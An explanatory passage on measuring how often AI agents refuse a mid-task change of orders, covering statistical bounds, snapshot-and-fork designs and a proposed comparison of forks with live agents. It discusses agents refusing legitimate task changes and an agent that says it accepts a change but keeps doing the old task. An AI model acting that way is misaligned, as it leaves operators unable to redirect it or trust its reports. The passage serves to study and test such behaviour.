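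Some standard methods fail to show the uncertainty when there are no refusals. In one set of runs without signatures by Biyani and colleagues, Grok 4.6 stopped in all 300 trials on SWE-bench, and the 95% interval for its non-compliance rate runs from 0.0% to 0.0%. The researchers calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from the 50 they had used and recalculating the rate. None of those tasks had a failure, so no draw could contain one. Treating the 300 trials as independent gives an upper bound of 1.0%. If the six trials on each task would always have had the same result, there were effectively only 50 independent trials, and the bound is 5.8%.

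### More snapshots or more forks

Forks of one snapshot share a history, so their answers tend to agree. Statisticians measure this agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between snapshots rather than between forks of the same snapshot. It is 1 if forks of the same snapshot always give the same answer, and 0 if they are no more alike than forks of different snapshots.

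Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this correlation for GPT-4o and GPT-5 by running each model 64 times on every question in a set that required web searches and other tools. It ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on the easiest. These figures are for whether an agent gets a question right. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for refusals, but 0.5 is a reasonable guess.

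If the operator makes T forks from each of n snapshots, and the correlation is ρ, their average is about as precise as the average from

nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Ten forks from each of 50 snapshots, with a correlation of 0.5, give 500 / 5.5, or about 91. At the lowest correlation that Mustahsan and colleagues measured, the same 500 forks would be worth about 134 independent trials, and at the highest about 63.

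The table shows other ways to use 500 forks with a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the upper bound on refusals if every fork accepts. This bound is approximate because the formula is for the precision of averages and works less well when no fork refuses.

| Snapshots | Forks from each | Equivalent independent trials | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 167 | 1.8% |
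| 50 | 10 | 91 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 78% |

For a fixed number of runs, it is therefore better to test more snapshots with fewer forks each.

How many trials the forks count as also depends on what the operator wants to know. If the question is only how the agent would respond at record 20,000, sixty forks from that moment with separate random seeds count as sixty trials, and the 4.9% bound applies. The same forks count as about two trials if the operator wants to know how the agent responds throughout the migration. Snapshots from one migration share instructions and a history, so even 500 of them would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves on a different job.

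### Comparing forks with a real change of task

The most direct check would be to fork an agent just before someone really changes its task, and see whether the forks and the live agent respond in the same way. No published study appears to have done this. The parts exist, though, and a company with many working agents could do it as follows:

1. Decide in advance which task changes to include, such as the next 200 that would do no harm if the agent refused, and how to score the responses.
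2. When someone sends one of these changes, pause the live agent between tool calls, hold the message, and copy the agent and its databases.
3. Send the message, word for word, to ten isolated forks, and store their responses where nobody can see them.
4. Deliver the message to the live agent.
5. Have someone score all eleven runs without knowing which one was live, then compare the forks with the live agent over all 200 cases.

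If a pause of several minutes would disturb the live job, the forks can run at the same time as the live agent. Each case should include an unaltered fork to check the copying.

The forks' responses have to stay hidden because an operator who sees a fork refuse may decide not to send the live order. The study would then lose the cases that could best show whether a refusal on a fork predicts one on the live system. Comparisons of offline scores with live results are prone to missing cases in this way. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) checks a fixed offline score for conversational AI against randomised live experiments on how much people use the product. Its results cover only the versions that completed both evaluations.

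The scorer should judge the agent by its actions, because an agent can say it accepts a change and then fail to act on it. Zou and colleagues describe a web agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave it a different starting point. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the form, so the agent reported times for the wrong journey. If the migration agent replies "switching to the report now", the scorer still has to check whether it is still moving records.

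An agent may also ask a question before it acts. On the live system, the person who sent the order can answer, but the forks need a stand-in. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built one for coding agents by extracting from a recorded session what the user wanted and what had led them to ask for it. A judge scored how closely its replies matched the real user's on a scale from 0 to 100. Single replies scored 53.2, but the score fell to 44.9 when the stand-in wrote three in a row. Until stand-ins improve, it would be safer to score each run up to the agent's first question and treat anything after that as a separate result.

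### How many real changes the comparison needs

Each case provides many forks but only one live response, and this limits the precision. Let m be the average refusal rate, ρ the correlation between runs from one snapshot, k the number of forks for each case, and N the number of cases. If forks and live agents really do have the same chance of refusing in each case, the standard error of the average difference between them is

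√( (1 − ρ) · m(1 − m) · (1 + 1/k) / N )

With m = 5%, ρ = 0.5, 200 cases and ten forks per case, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 percentage points, so the study could estimate the difference to within about 2.2 points. Using a hundred forks per case would narrow that only to 2.1 points, while doubling the number of real task changes to 400, with ten forks each, would narrow it to 1.6. The correlation reduces the standard error because each live response is compared with forks that share its history.

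Refusals may be too rare for the study to reveal much about them. If agents refused 5% of the time, the 200 live orders would produce about ten refusals. The most compliant models that Biyani and colleagues tested would probably produce none. The forks would then correctly predict acceptance every time, but always guessing acceptance would be just as accurate. If the fork and the live agent agreed in every case, that would still put their rate of disagreement in such cases below about 1.5%, assuming one fork per case and independent cases.

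The researchers could learn more from the same number of orders in two ways. They could use an agent that refuses more often, such as one built on Qwen 3.8 27B, the least compliant model in the Terminal-Bench replays. They could also measure something that varies even when the agent accepts, such as how many commands for the old task it issues after the order arrives. If forks of the migration agent typically finish the current batch and the live agent typically halts at once, the copies fail to reproduce something that affects the live agent's behavior, even though both responses count as acceptance.

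As with live logs, a good result would apply most directly to low-risk changes. Using forks to predict the response to a high-stakes order would still require assuming that the result also holds for such orders.

### The closest published work

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. The researchers let a coding agent work on a task, save its state and restore it twice. One copy continues as before, and the other faces a change, which may be a colleague's edit, a failed login or a revised goal. They did this for 120 scenarios, at nine points in each task, with 17 agents. GPT-6 Astra completed 67.35% of the unchanged tasks and 24.79% of the changed ones, and every other agent also did worse after a change.

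Both runs in each pair are copies, so SWE-Shift can't show how well a copy predicts a live agent. It also measures whether the agent completes the changed task correctly, so a refusal would count as a failure. One of its cases shows why a task-change test should check more than whether the agent agrees. A cancellation arrived after the agent had already caused an effect outside its workspace. The agent reversed that effect but still failed because it had not preserved the files in its workspace as required. To test whether a copy's answer predicts the live agent's, researchers would have to add a live run to each SWE-Shift pair and score acceptance separately from skill.

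A version that takes less work could start from recorded live responses, such as how agents responded when developers changed the goal in the sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues. The logs link each session to saved versions of its code, so researchers could rebuild the code as it stood when the goal changed, send the same message to several forks, and compare their actions with what the original agent did. Because the live response is already on record, nobody could adjust it to suit the forks.

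This would work only where the original model is still available and the saved code is close enough to the moment of the change. It would exclude most jobs that depend on outside services. Kim and colleagues kept only sessions that a new agent could redo without such services and in which the user had objected to something the agent did. That left 65 of the 109 sessions in one of their two collections. The sessions left to study would be the easiest to copy, and wouldn't include one where an agent works on two live databases.
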